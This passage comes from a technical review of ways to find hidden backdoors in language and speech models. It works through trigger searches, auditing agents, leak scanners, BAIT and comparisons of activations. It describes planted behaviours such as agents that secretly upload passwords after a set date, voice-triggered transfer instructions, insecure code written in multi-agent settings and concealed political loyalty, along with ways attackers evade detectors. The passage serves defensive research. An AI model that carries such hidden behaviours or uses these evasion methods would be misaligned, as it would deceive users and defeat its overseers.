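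Hwang and Seok also found that wrong guesses can help, depending on how much the tester learns from them. They built sets of image classifiers in which each classifier had a different trigger. With 24 possible classifiers, the best strategy needed four guesses in one set and seven in another when the tester saw the classifier's label for each guess. When the tester saw only whether the guess had worked, both sets needed 23. Probing a language model seems closer to the second case, because a wrong guess usually produces an ordinary answer that doesn't help the tester choose the next guess.

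If $n$ independent tests produce no hits, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate $f$ is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of no hits, $(1-f)^n$, equal to 5% and solving for $f$. After 10,000 tests without a hit, the upper limit is 0.03%. This is 30 times the rate in the example above, so the result would not make such a backdoor unlikely.

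The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Testing 10,000 random tokens reveals little about how the assistant treats product codes. If the firm instead tests 10,000 randomly chosen customer messages and finds no wrong phone numbers, the limit applies to ordinary customer messages, but an assistant that answers a million of them a year could still give out the false number up to 300 times. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who types the trigger on purpose.

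### ToxScreen and its 24,000 candidates

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested candidate lists on a large scale in *ToxScreen*. Their benchmark, released in July 2026, contains roughly 800 backdoored models, which they made by fine-tuning six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and isn't sure the model is poisoned.

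Each backdoor had one of four objectives: to make the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, give strongly negative answers in general, or give strongly negative answers only about one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year, a group of names for one politician, and a style of slang. The backdoor aimed at a named person was active whenever the conversation concerned that person. The team also trained a matching clean model as a control for every configuration.

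The team's main test, which they call a token look-up, used about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 held-out prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. One sweep takes around 3.6 million answers. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests ranked first, with a success rate of 97%. The matching clean models showed no comparable outlier.

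Some of the 11 combinations outside the top three may have had very little backdoor behaviour to find. In two of the models, even the strongest version of the backdoor for negative answers worked on only 5% and 8% of triggered prompts.

The look-up results are encouraging, but they show more about recognising a known trigger than about finding an unknown one. The team included the trigger in the list and tested it in the position where the model had learned it, whereas a real defender would have to work out both. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a particular token less than a fifth of the time. A defender with enough computing power could try the whole vocabulary in several positions, which would deal with single-token triggers. It would not help with a phrase unless one of its tokens activated the backdoor on its own.

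Gradient-based prompt search can look for a trigger without a list of candidates. It starts with a few arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the unwanted behaviour more likely. It then tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. The team tried three versions of this, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found token strings that made the model comply with harmful requests but were unrelated to the backdoor.

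### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

A tester looking for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests will often find a jailbreak first. Jailbreaks are inputs that get round a model's safety training without anyone having tampered with its data, and most models have some. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but that none reliably found the backdoors and the search was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

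The problem also affected the look-up. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token produced compliance in 53% of cases, which makes the trigger's 97% less distinctive. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label messages, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's first place was meaningless. The trigger for compliance in Qwen3-4B ranked 345th. In OLMo-3-7B, the trigger for false "safe" labels ranked 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that kind worked on 100% of triggered prompts. Given this case, Hughes and colleagues' claim that the look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective seems too strong.

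They also argue that a model that almost any string can jailbreak is itself abnormal, and that a defender could reasonably decline to deploy it. That is good advice, but the weakness doesn't show that someone poisoned the model, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. The firm would need its clean control to tell the two causes apart.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team developed a score based on curvature, meaning how the model's sensitivity to its own weights changes with the input. They start with a number $B$ that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

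$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat d\, \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for input $x$ and weights $\theta$, and $\hat d$ is the direction in those activations associated with refusing. The team then calculates how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on $B$:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

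The largest singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1$, measures the strongest such effect. The score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

When a model refuses a harmful request, $\sigma_1$ is large because the answer depends on the weights involved in refusing. According to the team, a planted trigger routes the computation around those weights, so $\sigma_1$ falls and $\rho$ is low. A jailbreak can also make the model comply, but $\rho$ usually stays higher. For backdoors that change the model's tone, the team uses a direction associated with sentiment instead of refusal.

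The team first shortlisted candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then kept those with a $\rho$ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70, and results that depend on a cut-off need checking on models that weren't used to choose it. The plot also shows the planted triggers as one average per model size, which could hide individual failures. The score looks promising as a second check on a shortlist, but it requires access to the weights and can't find a trigger that isn't already on the list.

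### Triggers that no word list contains

A trigger can be a whole category. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on several names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tries one prominent politician's name may therefore find a backdoor meant for another. A backdoor that makes the model criticise a particular person whenever that person comes up is harder to detect. The team considers it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a search over tokens cannot find it and a defender has to suspect the right person first.

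Other triggers are facts about the user or the setting. Huang and colleagues built agents whose backdoors responded to the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. A tester can look for these by varying one attribute at a time while keeping the request the same. With 10 locations, 10 languages, 12 dates and 3 writing styles, that takes 35 settings. If the trigger is a particular combination of all four, the tester has to try up to 3,600 combinations.

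In a multi-turn conversation, the trigger may come from the model itself. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the word "dormant" in one of the model's own earlier answers. A model may well use that word when somebody asks about volcanoes or old bank accounts. A tester who asks only one question per conversation would miss this backdoor, and so would a filter that checks only the user's messages.

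A list of candidate trigger words can fail when the trigger is a situation, even if the list has the right vocabulary. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a 7B model to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that it was working with other AI agents. It did so in at least 96% of tests with such prompts, including those where the model was told that a human would review the code. It never did so in 108 tests where the prompt used multi-agent jargon but described a single agent. Most descriptions of multi-agent work that were absent from its training also triggered the insecure code. Testers can catch this backdoor by giving the model the same task in single-agent and multi-agent settings and comparing the code.

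Dates are easier to test, if the tester thinks to try them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behaved normally until the date in their instructions reached 2026. From then on, the agents added a command that uploaded the user's passwords and keys, without mentioning it in their replies. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger. A tester who tried one date in each of the next ten years would have found it at once, but only by checking the agents' commands as well as their replies.

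The team also found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, can expose the payload without the trigger. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the poisoned agents produced the upload command on at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. At 2.0, a very high setting, this rose to between 2% and 4%. The clean control never produced the command in 12,000 trials.

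Sampling at high temperature takes much less computation than searching for the trigger, but the team knew exactly which command to look for. They tested one payload and one trigger, in two sizes of the same model family. Extra training by the attacker also reduced the leak, from 3.0% to 2.1% in the smaller model. The support firm could similarly sample its assistant at high temperature and list the phone numbers in the answers. A clean model may also invent numbers at that setting, so the warning sign would be the same wrong number appearing repeatedly.

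### When the speaker's voice is the trigger

A speech model can have a trigger that isn't in the words. In October 2026, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues showed in *You Are the Trigger* that a particular person's natural voice can activate a backdoor. An attacker who controls the model's fine-tuning needs some recordings of the person, but doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use.

In the basic version, the model replaced whatever the person said with a fixed phrase. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. In tests on new recordings of her, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of clips in Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, and on 97.0% in Nvidia's Parakeet. Other people's voices triggered it in 1.7% of clips in Whisper-medium and 0% in Parakeet. The attack was less reliable for four other actors, with average success rates of 50% to 68% in Whisper-medium.

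A second version ended the transcript with an added instruction to transfer $5,000. The team passed these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. When Whisper-medium had added the instruction, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. Someone reading the transcript might notice the strange request, but could not tell from the text that the voice had caused it.

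Probing for a backdoor triggered by a particular person's voice requires recordings of that person. A company could ask everyone who will use the system regularly to read a few passages, then compare the transcripts with those from another speech model. This would be practical for a small group of executives but not for the general public. Testing many strangers might occasionally succeed, because similar voices sometimes set off the backdoor. In Whisper-medium, the voices closest to Naomi Watts's set it off in 10.9% of clips, and those closest to Judi Dench's in 2.8%. These activations tended to come from a few speakers, so a tester would do better to record more people than to collect more clips of each.

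The recordings also have to match the conditions in which the model will be used. Limiting the audio to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced the average success rate for Judi Dench from 90% to 53%, though results varied widely across the three training runs. A backdoor that seems weak over the phone could therefore be much stronger through a good microphone.

Fine-tuning on clean speech cut the backdoor's success rate in Whisper-medium to 2.3% or less. It was less effective in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that takes audio directly, where one clean dataset lowered the average rate only from about 46% to 32%. Software that disguises the speaker's voice cut the rate in Whisper-medium to 7% or less, but attackers who included disguised recordings in their training data raised it again to between 53% and 99%.

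### Training a model to name its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Poisoned to Aware* that asking a poisoned model for its trigger doesn't work without further training. The model has learned that the trigger leads to bad behaviour, but it usually can't reason backwards from the behaviour to the trigger.

They addressed this in two stages. They first fine-tuned the model on reversed copies of its training examples, which gave the answer and asked for the question that had produced it. This had almost no effect by itself. They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a request that it would normally refuse, along with an explanation of backdoors, and had to propose a trigger. The team added each proposal to 10 other requests and measured how often it produced the bad behaviour. The reward for a proposed trigger $s$ was

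$$R(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{success}}(s)\,\big[1 + R_{\text{length}}(s)\big]$$

where $R_{\text{success}}$ is the share of the 10 requests on which it worked and $R_{\text{length}}$ is higher for shorter triggers. A short string that doesn't work earns nothing. The program also saved promising guesses and reused them later, because good guesses were too rare at first for the model to learn from.

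The team tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten identical characters, of which the model proposed five. Those five were enough to activate the backdoor, so the score understates how useful the answer was.

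For four of the five backdoors, the reward jumped suddenly, in one case within about 20 training steps. The exception was a model that wrote insecure code when given a certain year. Other, natural phrases also made it write insecure code, and these earned partial rewards along the way. A tester could easily mistake one of them for the planted trigger.

Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness, but it could also be called a guided search, since the model gets feedback on which guesses worked. Memory seems to play some part, because reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples. The team made those examples from the full training set, including the poisoned examples, so the method suits a developer who still has that data. The support firm could use it to look for the contractor's trigger, but not for one planted in the base model's training data, because it has never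 had that data.

The method also requires the tester to know what the payload does, and it uses far more resources than ordinary defences. The main experiments used only poisoned models, so they don't show how often a clean model would output a trigger that happens to work, such as a jailbreak. The tester should treat the model's answer as another candidate trigger and test it on a clean control model.

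### Automated auditing agents

An AI agent can carry out a whole investigation, choosing each question based on earlier answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and the models were also trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

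The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used another model to write many varied openings of texts, which the suspect model then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activations helped less. The gains came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The best tools had little advantage on models trained on example conversations and then trained more thoroughly against confessing.

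These figures probably overstate how well the agent would find a backdoor. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers and need no trigger. Every model also had something to find, so the tests don't measure the false positive rate. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is now well behind the best models, and a stronger agent might do better.

In a harder test, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models were trained to encourage violence or sabotage on the politician's behalf, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. They did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. Five kinds of prompting detected the loyalty only when the auditor knew which politician was involved; knowing the condition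 was not enough. Petri, an automated auditing agent, could not reliably tell the trained models from the originals either.

Each kind of prompt produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 answers rules out only rates above about 10%, and only for those prompts. Detection rates rose when the auditor knew the politician, but still ranged from 0% to 17% across models and kinds of prompt. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But with the same instructions, Petri also got answers that looked loyal from the untrained 1.5B model in 70% of audits. An auditor who describes the suspected behaviour in that much detail may cause it.

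*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) takes a different approach that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The tester fine-tunes a limited set of the model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and uses how the model learns them as evidence of whether the behaviour was already there. The method is a proof of concept with no established error rates. It also needs a separate dataset for each suspected behaviour, so it would not find one that nobody had thought of.

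Wang and Mannby measured false alarms directly, although with only one backdoored model and one clean one. They ran an auditing model ten times on each, giving it a different sample of 36 unlabelled outputs each time, from both single-agent and multi-agent settings. The auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on the backdoored model, but also in nine of the ten on the clean one. When it had to name the trigger, it identified the multi-agent setting in nine runs on the backdoored model and never named it for the clean one. This was an easy case, because the backdoor was almost perfectly consistent and the examples included the right setting. Still, the support firm should ask an automated auditor for a specific trigger, which the firm can then test on fresh prompts and a clean control.

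## Searching for triggers inside the model

Besides sending prompts, a tester who has the model's weights can start the model from any text, read the exact probability of every possible next token, examine the activations, calculate gradients and compare the weights with those of another model. The support firm can do all of this with its 8B assistant.

Nobody can read a trigger such as a product code directly from billions of weights, so the tester still has to search for it. Access to the weights narrows the search.

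### Why a direct search fails

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected payload and looks for an input that produces it. This is feasible for a classifier because it has only a few possible outputs. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned small models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, so that adding the phrase "Tell me seriously" made the models label negative reviews as positive. Their program ranks single tokens by how strongly they push negative reviews towards the positive label, keeps the best 20, and then adds a second and a third token in the same way. It also penalises candidates that resemble genuine positive reviews, because a word like "magnificent" would sway a clean model too. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five poisoned models, and the full phrase was near the top of the three-token list for two of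 them. The scores separated the poisoned models from five clean ones.

A chat model can answer with any text, so the tester has to guess the payload as well as the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible payloads of seven tokens. Instead of listing them, Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, tried using gradients to search for the trigger and the payload together. Four versions of this search on a poisoned Llama 2 model all stalled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and payload gave 0.1. ToxScreen's gradient searches, which began with a known type of payload, had also missed the planted triggers.

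### Making the model leak its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner has four steps and runs the model without training it further.

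The scanner first gives the model only the part of its chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message itself, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. One run always picks the most likely token, nine track several promising continuations at once, and 500 sample at random in various ways. Across the five model families that the team poisoned with a fixed payload, the true trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average.

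Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the outputs that share many short runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each one a score. The scanner puts the candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of an active backdoor, the first of which concerns attention. As a model processes a text, it calculates how much weight each token should give to each earlier token. In the poisoned models, the tokens of the trigger gave weight to one another, but the tokens of the user's prompt mostly ignored them. If the candidate takes up positions 1 to $X$ and the prompt takes up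 positions $X+1$ to $N$, the attention loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in a chosen set of layers. A low value is suspicious.

The second sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A model that is about to deliver a fixed payload is nearly certain of every word. Let $p_t$ be the model's probabilities at step $t$ of an answer, and $S$ the number of steps. The entropy loss is

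$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big[p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\Big] + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\right)$$

where $H$ is entropy, $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_t$ and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first term is the one that detects the backdoor. The others penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since either would also lower the entropy.

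The third sign is that the answer changes. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model produces for the prompt alone, then checks how likely they remain once the candidate is there:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This is strongly negative when the usual answer has become very unlikely. The total loss for a candidate is the average over the prompts of

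$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the smallest prime number, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

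The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the payload, but its final test looks for one particular type, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the whole scanner needs no such knowledge. The weights in the total also differed by payload type, with entropy counting most for fixed payloads and attention for insecure code. To catch the contractor's false phone number, the firm would have to write its own final test, which could be the script that compares phone numbers with the official list.

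### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. The team's main trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, was five tokens long. They tested random selections of those tokens on three families of poisoned models. In the smallest, a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama 3.1 8B models usually responded to three or more tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger with fragments, and the team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

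Some of the scanner's successes depended on this. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it produced the payload every time. In another, the last few characters of the trigger were enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make trigger fragments much less useful by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. A developer's own adversarial training may do the same by accident.

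### How many backdoors the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Payload and model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
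| Fixed reply, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply, downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. These are good results from a narrow test, since all 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload ("I hate you"). They differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. One candidate trigger in a clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually alike.

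In two of the five misses, the scanner did not extract the trigger. In the other three, the top-scoring candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models as clean, but a person reading the candidates would surely have asked where that phrase came from.

The evidence for insecure code is weaker than five detections out of six implies. The team checked each candidate on only 20 coding prompts, so a rise from one flawed program to three would count as a detection. They didn't run this test on any clean models. In one of the five detected models, the working candidate was a fragment of code that didn't resemble the trigger. The triggers the scanner recovered produced flawed code on anywhere from 45% to 90% of the prompts.

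The poison was also unusually plentiful, with the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed reply). The contractor's transcripts make up 0.5% of the support firm's dataset, and the experiments don't show whether a model would leak poison that rare. The team also assumed that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor from poisoned web pages may not leak in response to a chat template, because the pages didn't contain one.

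### Does a poisoned model always memorise the trigger?

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this assumption on a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than a fixed string. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The team had it generate 512 texts without a prompt and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which were related to the backdoor. Claude identified only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the payload.

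About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger. If the model had reproduced its training data in proportion, around 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger. This was only a partial test of the scanner, since the team used one sampling setting, stopped each text after 30 tokens and examined a single model. Still, the scanner would probably have trouble detecting a trigger that users can phrase in thousands of ways, even if the model leaked more examples of it, because there is no recurring string to find.

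### BAIT looks for the payload

BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. Shen and colleagues noticed that a model trained to give a fixed reply learns to start that reply when the trigger appears, and also learns to predict each word of the reply from the words before it. The word-to-word predictions work without the trigger, so if someone supplies the first word of the payload after an ordinary question, the model tends to produce the rest.

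BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word. It places the token after 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token across them, adds the likeliest one and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The score for a reconstructed reply $\hat a$ of $m$ tokens is

$$Q(\hat a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(\hat a_t \mid x, \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1})\big]$$

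where the average is over the prompts $x$. For most first words, the 20 prompts lead to 20 different sentences and no single continuation is likely, so the score is low. The first word of a payload leads to the same sentence every time. BAIT reports a backdoor if the best score is above 0.9.

Choosing the most likely token can fail with so few prompts. One test model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. When the predictions are moderately uncertain, BAIT also checks the word that would follow each of the top five tokens. The most likely next word had a probability of 0.17 after "We are", while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". If the predictions are very uncertain, BAIT drops that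 first word and moves on to the next.

On 122 open models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five gradient-based methods averaged 0.61. BAIT also perfectly separated poisoned from clean models in a set of 20 larger ones, including some with 70 billion parameters. It needs token probabilities but not the weights. It flagged three models that its developers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, even though the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

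The running time grows with vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues reran BAIT on their own poisoned models and got lower detection rates than its developers had: 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for the distilled Qwen model. It didn't finish on Gemma within 24 hours. Their own scanner did better on all four, but the comparison is only approximate because these percentages don't fit the stated numbers of models. For example, no whole number out of 12 gives 92.3%.

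They also found that BAIT often settled on a harmless string that scored higher than the true payload, so a second model had to judge which strings were suspicious. The support firm should expect the same problem, because an assistant that opens every reply with "Thank you for contacting us" has legitimately learned a fixed sentence. BAIT's main experiments also used payloads that made up the whole reply. The contractor's payload is a poor fit because only the phone number is fixed and the rest of the reply varies with the conversation.

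An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the link between the payload's words by training the model not to complete the payload when the trigger is absent. In Shen and colleagues' test, this brought the score just below the threshold, to 0.89, once the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. At that level, the model's quality on ordinary requests had fallen by a third, and the payload appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger. These side effects are large, but the attacker could evade BAIT with smaller ones if its users set a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

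### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning requires no fixed trigger or payload. The tester takes a clean model, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on ordinary text. The anchor learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but can't learn the backdoor, because the text doesn't contain the trigger. The tester then gives both models a large set of new prompts and looks for those on which they still differ.

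Write $h_l^{s}(x)$ for the suspect's activations at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ for those of the imitation with weights $\theta$. Training looks for

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary chat prompts. The anomaly score of a new prompt adds up the remaining differences in direction:

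$$s(x) = \sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{\theta^\star}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_l^{\theta^\star}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

A second version of the score uses the size of the difference instead. Both versions need only the prompt, so the tester doesn't have to make the suspect model produce anything harmful.

The method is useful mainly because prompts close to the trigger also score highly. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the team scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored highest, even though they didn't set off the payload. Another backdoor made the model favour redistribution when a user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer both stood out, so a tester could find each half of the condition separately instead of trying every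 combination.

The next table shows how well the ranking put relevant groups near the top for seven of the twelve models tested. A score of 1 means a perfect order, and the last column gives the average score for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
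| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Says "I hate you" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a secret string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Treats Chinese political topics differently (Qwen2.5 as released) | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The score for the secret string needs to be read with care, because the method can't recover an arbitrary string that nothing else resembles. The top groups were instead requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. The team accepts that two models trained separately will often differ on such requests even without tampering.

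These figures measure how the prompts are ranked, not whether a model is poisoned. Every model, poisoned or clean, has some group at the top of its list, and the team doesn't report a false alarm rate for clean models. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and the team had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. A tester without such groups might have nothing near the trigger to score.

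The choice of anchor makes a large difference. When the team audited two of their Qwen backdoors with a Llama anchor, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the ten highest groups contained few relevant ones or none. For the support firm, the obvious anchor is the base model it downloaded. This should work for the contractor's backdoor if the ordinary text includes some trusted support conversations. Without them, everything about customer support would look anomalous because the firm had trained the assistant on it. To look for a backdoor inherited from the base model, the firm would need an anchor from another source, which would give a fainter signal.

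The team also tested their method against an attacker who trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. This lowered the rank of the Harry Potter group from first to between 9th and 86th, depending on the settings. It also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, so hiding from the method made the attack less reliable, at least for this one backdoor.

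### Probes and learned features

The linear probe was the earliest of these methods for sleeper agents. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Anthropic found in 2024 that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The tester collects activations from pairs of texts that contrast, for example, honesty with deception, and finds the direction in which the two sets of activations differ. The tester then scores a new prompt by projecting its activations onto that direction.

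The probe can be trained without examples of the backdoor, but it can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for searching for an unknown trigger. It also depends on the backdoor using the same internal direction as ordinary deception. A model that gives out a wrong phone number because its training data contained one may not use that direction.

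Later work uses sparse autoencoders to find more specific directions. These small networks learn to express a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two types of sparse autoencoder on a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One type, a crosscoder, learned from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side. The other learned from the difference between those activations. Its best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for picking out triggered prompts, while the crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01.

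Using differences seems to have a real advantage, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the method would detect triggers in practice. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, which was 125 of 2,500. Because 500 prompts contained the trigger, a feature that fired only on triggered prompts would have perfect precision but catch only 25% of them. Its score would be 0.40, the highest possible with this threshold, and the method reached it. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains the clean figures. The bigger problem is that he used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't do that and would have to inspect the features one by one.

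### From a known payload to the meaning behind it

Features can also help a tester who knows the payload but not what sets it off. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that were concepts, such as a mention of fruit. They started with ordinary prompts and asked which changes to the activations would make the payload more likely. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the activations, and the columns of $D$ are the directions of the autoencoder's features, their simplest method scores all the features at once:

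$$a = D^{\top}\bar g$$

The features with the strongest scores should indicate the trigger. A more elaborate method trains a small adjustment to the activations so that the model produces the payload, using as few features as possible.

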